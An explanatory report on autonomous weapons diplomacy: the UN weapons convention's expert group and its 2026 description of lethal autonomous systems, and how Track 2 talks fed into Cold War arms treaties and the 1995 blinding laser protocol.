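# Track 2 diplomacy and the search for a treaty on autonomous weapons

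## Autonomous weapons, unofficial diplomacy and the UN weapons convention

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, or the weapons convention). In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the convention's 128 parties met in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one.

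Former officials, retired officers and scholars from rival states meet privately, alongside the official talks, to discuss autonomous weapons, and they pass ideas to their governments. Diplomats call this Track 2. Unofficial talks contributed to several arms treaties during the Cold War. The movement of ideas, texts or people from such talks into official policy is called transfer. It is uncertain how much transfer has taken place on autonomous weapons, and why the United States, Russia and China join some forums, block others and stay away from a few.

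### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States in Geneva argued for a decade about how to define these weapons, and they now have a working description. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the expert group, or GGE; UN texts shorten the weapons to LAWS) adopted a report whose paragraph 25 describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. Aurel Sari analyses the wording phrase by phrase in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

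A loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that waits around a set area until there is a target to hit, can be either a remotely guided weapon or an autonomous one. According to UNODA, either an operator on the ground or the drone's own sensors may locate the target. The drone is an autonomous weapon system if its sensors can find the target and it can then attack unaided, but it is a remotely guided weapon if the operator has to find the target, because a person then selects what to hit.

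AI that only proposes targets differs from an autonomous weapon. UNODA gives the example of a computer-vision system that points out notable objects to its human operator but cannot act against them. Such tools belong to the wider class of AI-enabled weapons and targeting, in which AI helps to find or rank targets while a person may still decide whether to strike. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. An anti-vehicle mine works on a simple trigger once a soldier has armed it, and armies have used weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions for decades.

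Paragraph 25's description is broad partly because it depends on what a weapon can do. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the purpose of a design and its primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms. (The United Nations published his remarks as a machine transcript, which is not an official record.) A drone that can hunt by itself would therefore seem to count even if its crew always steers it by hand.

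In den Bosch also explained that people, not the machine, have chosen the group of targets when the personnel who plan or carry out an attack pick out a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of target, such as armoured vehicles, and leave the system to work out which objects in that class to attack, the system still fits the description.

The words "operating together" also widen the scope. Earlier drafts referred to components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. In den Bosch said that the new phrase conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the older wording would have left the station out. Modern forces increasingly link many sensors, analytical programs and weapons in one network, and the sensor that spots a target and the weapon that hits it may change from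 one strike to the next. Sari argues that the new wording, read literally, could cover parts of such a network merely because they can contribute to an autonomous strike. The distinction between a tool that proposes targets and a weapon that attacks them, which is clear for a single drone, is much less clear for a network.

None of this is binding. In a statement the same evening, Türkiye called the paragraph descriptive and said it did not prejudge later understandings. The paragraph also does not specify what role a person must play. Most states want a standard of "meaningful human control", but the United States rejects the phrase as undefined.

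### The law that already applies

The expert group starts from the premise that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies in full to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. Three of its principles come up in almost every session:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects.
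- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects it to cause would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack** oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, for instance through the choice of weapon or timing, or by a warning.

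These duties fall on states and on people. A commander who launches a weapon that will choose its own target has to make the required judgements before launch, knowing less about what the weapon will encounter. Most states in the group conclude that the law needs additional rules, but several military powers, including Russia and the United States, say the existing rules are enough.

### How the weapons convention works

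States adopted the convention on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. It aims to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text is a framework treaty that sets out how states join and how they add new rules. Almost all the rules about weapons are in separate protocols. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists five, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

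A state can join the convention without accepting every protocol. In July 2023, the convention had 126 parties, of which 119 had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments but only 97 had accepted the one on explosive remnants. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would bind only the states that chose to accept it.

The framework design was supposed to let the parties respond to new weapons as they appeared, but they have not used it much. The most recent protocol, from 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded ordnance. The parties last restricted types of weapons when they banned blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened the rules on mines in 1996.

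The parties meet every year and hold a Review Conference every five years. Expert groups do the detailed work between these meetings. The group on autonomous weapons dates from 2016. Every party may attend and other states may observe. Usually 80 to 100 governments take part, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, whose author sat on the US delegation from 2022 to 2025. They include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), academics and campaign groups also attend and speak.

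An expert group may do only what its mandate from the parties permits, so diplomats will spend days on a single verb. A group with a mandate to "consider" a subject can write a report about it, but needs a mandate to "negotiate" before it can draft a treaty. The mandate for 2024 to 2026 fell between these two. The parties settled it at their meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023, according to the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. They asked the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration.

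Before 2024 the parties renewed the mandate each year, and the group had two one-week sessions to find agreed language. It dropped whatever it could not settle by the last night, and much of that work was lost when the next year's talks began. The three-year mandate let In den Bosch keep a single draft, the rolling text, through most of 30 days of formal meetings. He described the process to the parties a week after the adoption, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opened with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so in the final week a delegation could still reopen a sentence it had accepted long before.

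Consensus in this setting means that no state objects, so a government may dislike a text and still let it pass. Türkiye said that it was ready to join the consensus in September 2026, while stating for the record that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that 130 countries have signalled support for a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Under the consensus rule, a single state can still block a text by objecting to it.

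Unlike the weapons convention, the UN General Assembly decides by vote, and a simple majority is normally enough, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, also votes. In October 2025 UN members passed a resolution to hold informal exchanges on military AI, although the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither country could prevent the meeting in June 2026, but the United States stayed away. A majority can therefore go ahead, but the states with the most advanced weapons may not follow, and the Assembly's resolutions, unlike treaties, do not generally bind governments. Many military powers prefer the weapons convention because they can block proposals they dislike there.

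### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Everything described so far is Track 1 diplomacy, which means official talks between governments. Diplomats and serving officers speak for their states and follow instructions from their capitals. They can make commitments within those instructions, though a treaty will usually still need approval at home. This authority also makes them cautious, because the other side will remember any concession they hint at.

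Participants in Track 2 diplomacy are former officials, retired officers, scholars and other experts from states in dispute. They speak for themselves and have no authority to commit their governments. A retired general can therefore say that his country could probably accept a certain limit without binding it to that limit, but this also means nobody can rely on what he says. Participants can promise only their own effort, such as writing a joint paper or briefing a former colleague in the ministry. Their independence varies. A professor at a private university and a researcher at a state institute may both count as unofficial, even if only the researcher needs permission to travel.

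In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join the non-officials, usually in a private capacity. They do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them, although the other participants know where they work. What they hear reaches their governments sooner than a Track 2 paper would. They also tend to be more guarded than retired officials.

The term "Track Two" comes from the Cold War. The psychiatrist William Davidson and the American diplomat Joseph Montville gave unofficial diplomacy this name, as a counterpart to official diplomacy, in *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (1981). The article, published in the magazine Foreign Policy, dealt with what Americans and Russians could constructively discuss, including strategic arms limitation.

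Track 2 is a dialogue among people from rival states, normally held out of public view. Events where experts inform or lobby the diplomats at an official meeting are not Track 2. For the expert group's last session, for example, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) planned four morning workshops, open to all delegates, on realistic situations in which forces might use autonomous weapons. UNODA lists them in the programme alongside events by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

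### From an idea to a binding treaty

A treaty passes through roughly six steps, and unofficial talks have more room at some of them than at others.

| Step | What governments do | Where unofficial talks can act |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Exchange views and look for common terms | Most freely: participants can try out definitions and learn what the other side fears |
| Mandate | Agree on the sentence that authorises negotiation | By suggesting wording and sounding out objections before a state makes them in public |
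| Negotiation | Bargain over the text, under instructions | From outside the room, with technical papers and compromise language |
| Adoption | Accept the finished text, by consensus or by vote | Hardly at all |
| Signature | Signal that they intend to join | Through advice to ministers |
| Ratification | Complete the procedure at home, often with a vote in parliament, and accept the treaty as binding | Through testimony and public argument |

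A protocol to the weapons convention combines the last two steps. Each government notifies the UN that it consents to be bound, without signing the protocol, and the protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth notice.

The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade but have yet to agree on a mandate to negotiate. Løvold describes what such a mandate could look like. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed an expert group, open to all parties, that would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The proposal itself contained no prohibitions or restrictions. It would have built on the elements that all the parties in the expert group had accepted in September, and it still needed the consent of governments that wanted to continue discussions without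 starting negotiations.

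## How unofficial talks fed into arms treaties during the Cold War

Nobody can yet judge the unofficial dialogues on military AI by their results, because no treaty has come out of them. The Cold War talks between American and Soviet scientists are easier to assess because treaties followed several of them, historians have since worked in the Russian archives, and people on both sides have written down what they remember.

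### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the smaller groups

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named after the village in Nova Scotia where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met in 1957. They were answering an appeal by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. The physicist Niels Bohr had suggested similar talks to Roosevelt and Churchill while the United States was still building the first atomic bomb. According to the American Physical Society (APS, 1996), Churchill thought Bohr should be locked up. Physicists from the two sides could meet again only after Stalin died in 1953.

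The participants' governments took an interest in Pugwash. According to *Arms control physics* (von Hippel, 1989), the discussions sometimes amounted to an informal "backchannel" for possible arms control initiatives. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, went on to organise several US-Soviet projects, and much of the published record of the 1980s comes from him and his partners. They had good access, but they also had a stake in believing that their work mattered.

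Smaller groups grew up around Pugwash. The Soviet-American Disarmament Studies Group, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, first met in 1965 and continued for ten years (Adler 1992, *The emergence of cooperation*). The American physicist Richard Garwin recalls discussing deep cuts in both nuclear arsenals with Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist who took part in Pugwash and Doty's group and later advised Mikhail Gorbachev. The Dartmouth conferences, which began at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960 (1959 according to Adler), brought together prominent Soviets and Americans, including non-scientists.

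### Limits on missile defence, 1964 to 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. The Soviet Union intercepted a missile in a test in 1961 and then began to build a system around Moscow. Its leaders saw nothing to negotiate about because they believed, in Timerbaev's (2023) summary, that "defense is good, offense is evil". Roland Timerbaev worked on arms control in the Soviet foreign ministry at the time, and his memoirs describe how the ministry changed its position.

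American scientists had reached the opposite view, partly through arithmetic. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, explains the arithmetic in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (1986). If an air defence shoots down a tenth of the bombers on each raid, a fleet of a hundred shrinks to ninety, then to eighty-one. Against ordinary bombs, the defender survives because the fleet wears away before it has done enough damage. But with nuclear weapons, one bomber that gets through can destroy a city. By the same reasoning, a missile shield that stopped nine warheads in ten would let ten through from an attack of a hundred.

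The defence could also make matters worse, because an enemy who saw it under construction would build more missiles to overwhelm it. Both countries would then have larger arsenals and be no safer.

Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a short paper, "Ballistic Missile Defense and the Arms Race", at the twelfth Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, held from 27 January to 1 February 1964. Von Hippel writes that in conversations with Soviet colleagues that year, American scientists proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems, arguing that the systems would fail against a determined adversary and speed up the arms race.

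Soviet officials did not welcome the idea of limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. In November 1964 the Soviet military paraded what appeared to be an ABM system. More than a year later Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main thinkers behind the ABM programme, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin and asked him, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence.

By then the Soviet foreign ministry had begun to act on missile defence. Kirill Novikov, who headed its international organisations division, believed that nobody could build an effective defence for the whole country and that trying would only provoke the Americans into adding offensive missiles. He told Timerbaev to collect every American approach on the subject, whether it had come through an ambassador, a deputy minister or a Soviet scholar at Pugwash. By late 1965 or early 1966 Timerbaev had enough material to use. The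 foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, removed only a three-month deadline from a note before signing it, and the note asked the Politburo to order a full review.

On 18 March 1966 Moscow told Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, to sound out the Americans about limiting ABM systems and offensive missiles together. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was unenthusiastic about the package. The Soviet public position did not change, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still spoke against limiting missile defences when he met President Lyndon Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967.

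Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to press for a treaty, as von Hippel recounts in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). In his earlier article, von Hippel credits two senior Soviet scientists with helping to persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, the head of the fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences.

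In mid-1968 Johnson and Kosygin agreed to negotiate on defensive and offensive weapons together. The Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia that summer helped delay the talks until late 1969. The two governments concluded the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles in May 1972.

Timerbaev dates what seems to have been the first American approach to 16 January 1964, when Foster and McNamara spoke with Dobrynin. The Pugwash conference in Udaipur opened eleven days later, too late to have given the governments the idea.

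In Adler's account, which fits that order of events, an "epistemic community" of American strategists and scientists worked out a theory of arms control at home, the US government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler uses the term for a network of recognised experts in a field who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a policy goal. The evidence came from histories, memoirs, congressional testimony and exchanges with participants such as the economist Thomas Schelling. On this view, Pugwash would be one of several routes by which an American idea reached Moscow. Gell-Mann also described a modest influence, recalling that three colleagues talked to fairly high officials and that the idea "caught hold a little bit in both governments".

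Moscow also had its own reasons for accepting the treaty. Adler lists several, including that Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in the technology, knew that American missiles would soon carry several warheads each, and wanted recognition as equals and money for the civilian economy. Kaufman, in *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy* (online 2011), tested competing models of Soviet policy and concluded that an organisational model best explains why Moscow accepted the treaty.

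Timerbaev's file is good evidence that messages passed through scholars reached the foreign ministry and helped prompt a high-level review. But he filed them together with messages from the American government, so nobody can now tell how much influence each had. The talks probably helped a minority in Moscow win an argument sooner, but the evidence does not support the claim that there would have been no treaty without them.

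### Seismic monitors at the test sites, 1986 to 1996

By the 1980s the two governments had swapped positions on missile defence, as Nazarkin (2021) points out in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. President Ronald Reagan wanted a space-based shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and his administration now read the ABM Treaty broadly enough to allow tests in space. Moscow insisted that such work stay in the laboratory. With the main talks stuck on this issue, Gorbachev made nuclear testing the subject of his first arms control initiative. He stopped Soviet tests from 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same.

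The Reagan administration refused to halt nuclear testing, partly on the ground that nobody could verify a halt. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had also left underground tests legal because each side distrusted the other's proposals for verification. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that American opponents of a ban made exaggerated claims that the Soviets could muffle an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern, and that Soviet officials were suspicious of the American demand for a large yearly quota of inspections. Official meetings of scientists had not helped. When the two governments sent experts to settle the seismology in 1959, the experts interpreted the data along national lines, according to Physics Today.

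Better instruments had changed the technical question since then. On 14 September 1979 a seismic array in Norway recorded a magnitude-5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. The quake drowned out everything else between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, the range normally used for earthquakes, but a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometres away, stood out as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Stations near the site with high-frequency instruments could do much better. Von Hippel showed this seismogram to Gorbachev in July 1986.

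Velikhov proposed a private monitoring project to von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985. The following May they held a workshop in Moscow for Western groups that might carry it out. The US government was unlikely to let one candidate, a seismologist from the US Geological Survey, take part. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, would go ahead only if the United States joined the moratorium. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, whose physicist Thomas Cochran had drawn up his own plan.

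On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The NRDC estimated its first-year costs at $2.4 million. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with portable instruments on 9 July. They planned to add seismometers, placed in boreholes about 100 metres deep, that could detect explosions of a few tons.

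Velikhov later told von Hippel that many Politburo members disliked the seismic station project. When Gorbachev then wondered whether to let it proceed, Velikhov recalled, he said "Sorry boss" and told him the Americans were already there. Soviet documents suggest the project had more official backing than this story implies. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and five other senior officials had sent the party leadership a memo about it on 25 June. The CPSU Central Committee accepted their recommendations in *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), on the day the team arrived. It put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview in Pravda and a television report. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, of "a strong suspicion" that the Soviets had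 more than scientific reasons.

The project was more fully private on the American side, where the government both hindered and helped it. The administration would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada sites unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring the size of large explosions. But the NRDC reported "quiet encouragement" from within the executive branch, and its chairman's contacts there sped up the export permits. The Soviet team reached Nevada two years later.

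The quickest political effect was in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first binding moratorium it had passed. The NRDC credited the vote to moderates such as Les Aspin, who took the stations as a sign that Moscow was changing its mind about verification. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. No moratorium became law until October 1992, when President George H. W. Bush signed one that also directed the executive to negotiate a complete ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. By 1992, however, the Soviet Union no longer existed and its last test had been in 1990, so Washington gave up much less by halting tests than it would have in 1986.

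The evidence of influence is firmer for an older agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused Moscow of a "likely violation". American analysts had overestimated the size of Soviet tests because they misjudged how differently the rock at the two sites carries seismic waves. The joint team measured that difference using chemical explosions. From April 1988, an American research consortium and the US Geological Survey continued the private project's work with government money. The treaty's new verification protocol names three Soviet stations that the United States may use to measure tests. Two of them, Arti and Obninsk, came out of the NRDC's agreement with the Academy, according to *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*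 (Cochran, 1990).

People disagree about whether this counted as a success. The Arms Control Association, in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, credits the physicists with breaking the deadlock. It says they proposed that each country let Soviet and American teams measure one of its tests, using both seismology and the hydrodynamic method, which records the shock wave at close range. The governments did so in 1988 and later ratified the treaty. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, also say the project got negotiations moving, though both work at the institute that supplied the Soviet seismologists.

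Cochran, who had conceived the project, was more sceptical about what the governments did with it. In comments to the Senate intelligence committee, he called the administration's insistence on hydrodynamic measurement a successful tactic to head off a complete ban. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official under Reagan, who had written in 1988 that the more time the two sides wasted on monitoring techniques, "the easier it will be to stave off" such a ban. If Cochran was right, officials took up monitoring, the scientists' subject, to avoid the complete ban the scientists wanted. Cochran still urged the Senate to ratify.

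### How ideas reached the people in charge

Ideas passed between the two sides partly because they came to share a technical vocabulary. In 1983, after Reagan announced his missile defence plan, Velikhov and his colleagues in the newly formed Committee of Soviet Scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. They recalled how American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds, which they had not. In 1985, twenty-one years after Udaipur, Gorbachev, whom Velikhov and Sagdeev had advised, used the American scientists' argument against Reagan's plan, telling Time magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy" and could "whip up the arms race in all areas".

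Unofficial meetings also let people try out a proposal before any government had to accept or refuse it. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who knew the uranium market, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that Moscow could dilute the highly enriched uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. If Mikhailov had disliked the idea, it would have gone no further. Instead, the two governments made a deal that turned 500 tons of weapons uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, into half the fuel for American reactors between 1993 and 2013, as von Hippel and colleagues recount. Mikhailov was a serving official, so this was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

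Some participants moved into positions of influence. Velikhov travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power, and became a close adviser. Soviet scientists who had met Americans quietly in the early 1980s were, in von Hippel's word, "catapulted" into top advisory posts. American participants usually influenced policy through consultation. In May 1993 von Hippel and two other physicists joined a two-day meeting with the Department of Energy and the heads of its weapons laboratories. Afterwards Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary concluded that the country did not need the few safety and reliability tests that the 1992 law still allowed.

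The most common channel was a report to a government official. The US National Academy of Sciences began a dialogue with its Soviet counterpart in 1981 to advise the American government on opportunities for arms control. But Gell-Mann recalled that an early study against missile defence had little influence because it was classified. He had wrongly assumed that all the important people in government would have the necessary clearances.

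Scientists could bypass officials who would not listen. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists the movement's strategies as joint policy proposals, appeals to the other side's public or legislature, and direct action. The seismic project used all three, and its leaders concluded that visits and demonstrations attract far more attention than papers.

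### Talks that changed little

The same people, with the same access and methods, failed to secure a verified limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. Moscow wanted to limit these missiles in the talks that led to the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), but American negotiators said that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. Velikhov and Cochran set out to disprove this. On 5 July 1989, on the Black Sea, a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from a warhead aboard the cruiser Slava from as far as 70 metres away. START nevertheless contained no verified limit on the missiles. The United States agreed only to a political commitment that neither side would deploy more than 880. Washington apparently had reasons other than the technical objection for resisting a verified limit.

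In 1990, a joint American and Soviet study group published a method for verifying that a country had dismantled its warheads without revealing their design. The US Department of Energy did not rebut the method, but questioned its value when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviets had. The group answered that traces in the graphite of old reactors show how much plutonium the reactors have made. An American national laboratory confirmed that this technique works, but no arms control agreement has used it.

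An idea can also enter official policy and still lead to no treaty. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its own newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired Gromyko's 1962 proposal at the United Nations that each side keep a minimum deterrent as a halfway stage to complete disarmament. Even if Pugwash was right about its influence, the governments never agreed on complete disarmament.

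Unofficial talks have achieved less outside the superpower relationship. In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Çuhadar (2009) compared four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and traced what each contributed to the official negotiations. Only one carried through to a negotiated outcome. *Tracking for peace* (2013) describes obstacles that limited the effect of Israeli-Palestinian Track 2 on political reality.

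### Did the talks cause the treaties?

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the most thorough case that unofficial talks mattered. It uses Russian archives and interviews with Russian and Western activists and policymakers to follow the scientists' and physicians' networks from Khrushchev to the first Yeltsin years. According to a review by Abrams (2001), the book compares the networks' influence with rival explanations in each period. Abrams was persuaded that Gorbachev's test moratorium was "at least in part" the networks' doing. Many observers disagree and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. Historians of Pugwash are cautious, and Kraft (2018) repeats Evangelista's remark that "we know remarkably little" about the impact of such groups.

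One reason is that this kind of influence is hard to measure. Officials seldom record where they got an idea, and they may hear the same one from several sources in a month. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023) used interviews to study the wars in Yemen and Syria. It found cases of effective transfer and many obstacles to it, and it includes an appendix on the difficulty of tracking transfer. Interviews are also biased, since the people who remember a workshop best are those who ran it.

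Gorbachev had refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan accepted limits on his planned missile defence shield. In early 1987, at a scientists' forum in Moscow that von Hippel helped to organise, the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that the shield would never have much military value and that Gorbachev should accept the cuts anyway. Von Hippel (2017) recalls that the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later. That December, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated 2,611 land-based missiles.

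The Soviet leadership was already changing course when the scientists met in February, so the forum's timing alone doesn't show that it was decisive. That same month Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote a memo urging him to separate the two issues, and the US Congress had by then confined the shield to research and development. Sakharov could speak in Moscow only because he had been free since December, after seven years of internal exile. The scientists gave the leadership a respected public argument for a concession it had begun to consider.

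The other cases roughly follow this pattern. Governments used the talks once they were at least half willing to act, and the talks then affected how soon they acted and what they put in the text. Where a government was unwilling, as Washington was over cruise missiles at sea, good technical work did not change its position. The talks had less influence than participants have often claimed, but they still mattered, because a half-willing government may do nothing for years if it cannot see a workable proposal.

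### When transfer tends to occur

Unofficial talks need political will first if they are to influence official negotiations. In Çuhadar's one successful case, the negotiators were also open to outside information, and the organisers of the unofficial talks had worked deliberately to get their results to the negotiators. Neither condition arises automatically. Novikov and Timerbaev, for example, spent about two years gathering messages before they presented them to the minister.

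Participants on both sides need access to their top leaders. Çuhadar found that transfer stalled when people and ideas reached one side's negotiations but not the other's. The seismic project had a similar imbalance. Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev directly, while the NRDC had no comparable contact in the White House and had to work through Congress. Six years passed between the House vote and the law.

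Unofficial talks are also more likely to help when the obstacle to a treaty is specific and removable. Seismologists could use measurements to answer the claim that a test ban could not be verified, but anyone trying to verify the software of an autonomous weapon would have no such measurement. A general fear of the other side's intentions is much harder to address. *Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye, 2007), a RAND study of arms control dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, treats changing policy as only one of three roles for Track 2. The other two are teaching participants to think about security in cooperative terms and adapting outside ideas to local conditions. The limits it examines include the choice of participants, domestic politics and regional hostility. The study recommends a wider range of participants and mentors with standing at home.

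The structure of the state also mattered. In the Soviet system very few people could get a hearing, but an idea that reached the general secretary could become policy quickly. After 1989 more people could speak and more institutions had a say in policy. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that disarmament advocates in Moscow were then freer to promote their policies but less able to get them carried out.

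## Treaties on lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, 1995 to 2008

Most of the Cold War treaties were between two governments. A treaty on autonomous weapons would involve many more, and the two sides in Geneva cite different precedents. Those who want to keep the subject in the weapons convention point to its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties adopted by consensus before armies had deployed the weapon widely. Those who would rather negotiate outside the convention cite the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing states made without the United States, Russia and China.

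### Blinding lasers

A laser aimed at the eye can destroy the retina almost instantly. Sweden first proposed a ban on using lasers this way in 1973, according to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995). Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC took up the cause.

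Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC convened four meetings of experts on blinding laser weapons. The experts examined whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons, what the beams do to the eye, and how sudden blindness compares with other battlefield injuries. The comparison mattered because opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting most participants recommended a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, although they disagreed about whether existing law already banned blinding lasers. Governments adopted such a protocol in 1995. This is a fairly clear case of experts' ideas becoming official policy, but it took years of lobbying.

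The parties had called the 1995 Review Conference to tighten the rules on landmines, and most of them did not want a distraction. Sweden had to press hard before they would allow for a new protocol on lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of one and only the United States opposed it outright. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit.

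That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia. The company promised in its sales leaflet that the laser would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a laser mounted on an M16 rifle that could blind people up to a kilometre away. According to Doswald-Beck, the two products ended the indifference of ministries that had thought such weapons were a long way off.

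The American position changed over the summer. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten US laser programmes, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry on 31 July to ask for a ban on deliberate blinding. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations to ban them. One of his officials, Jan Lodal, said blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. In October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, about a month after the Army ordered the first 20 for $12 million.

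The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. A few governments had settled the most disputed wording among themselves and presented it to the others as the only possible version. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans states from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. States may still develop and produce such lasers. The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses. The United States and Britain also insisted on an exemption for accidental blinding and for lasers aimed at optical equipment, which campaigners called a serious loophole. Binoculars concentrate a beam, so a soldier using them is in more danger than one who isn't.

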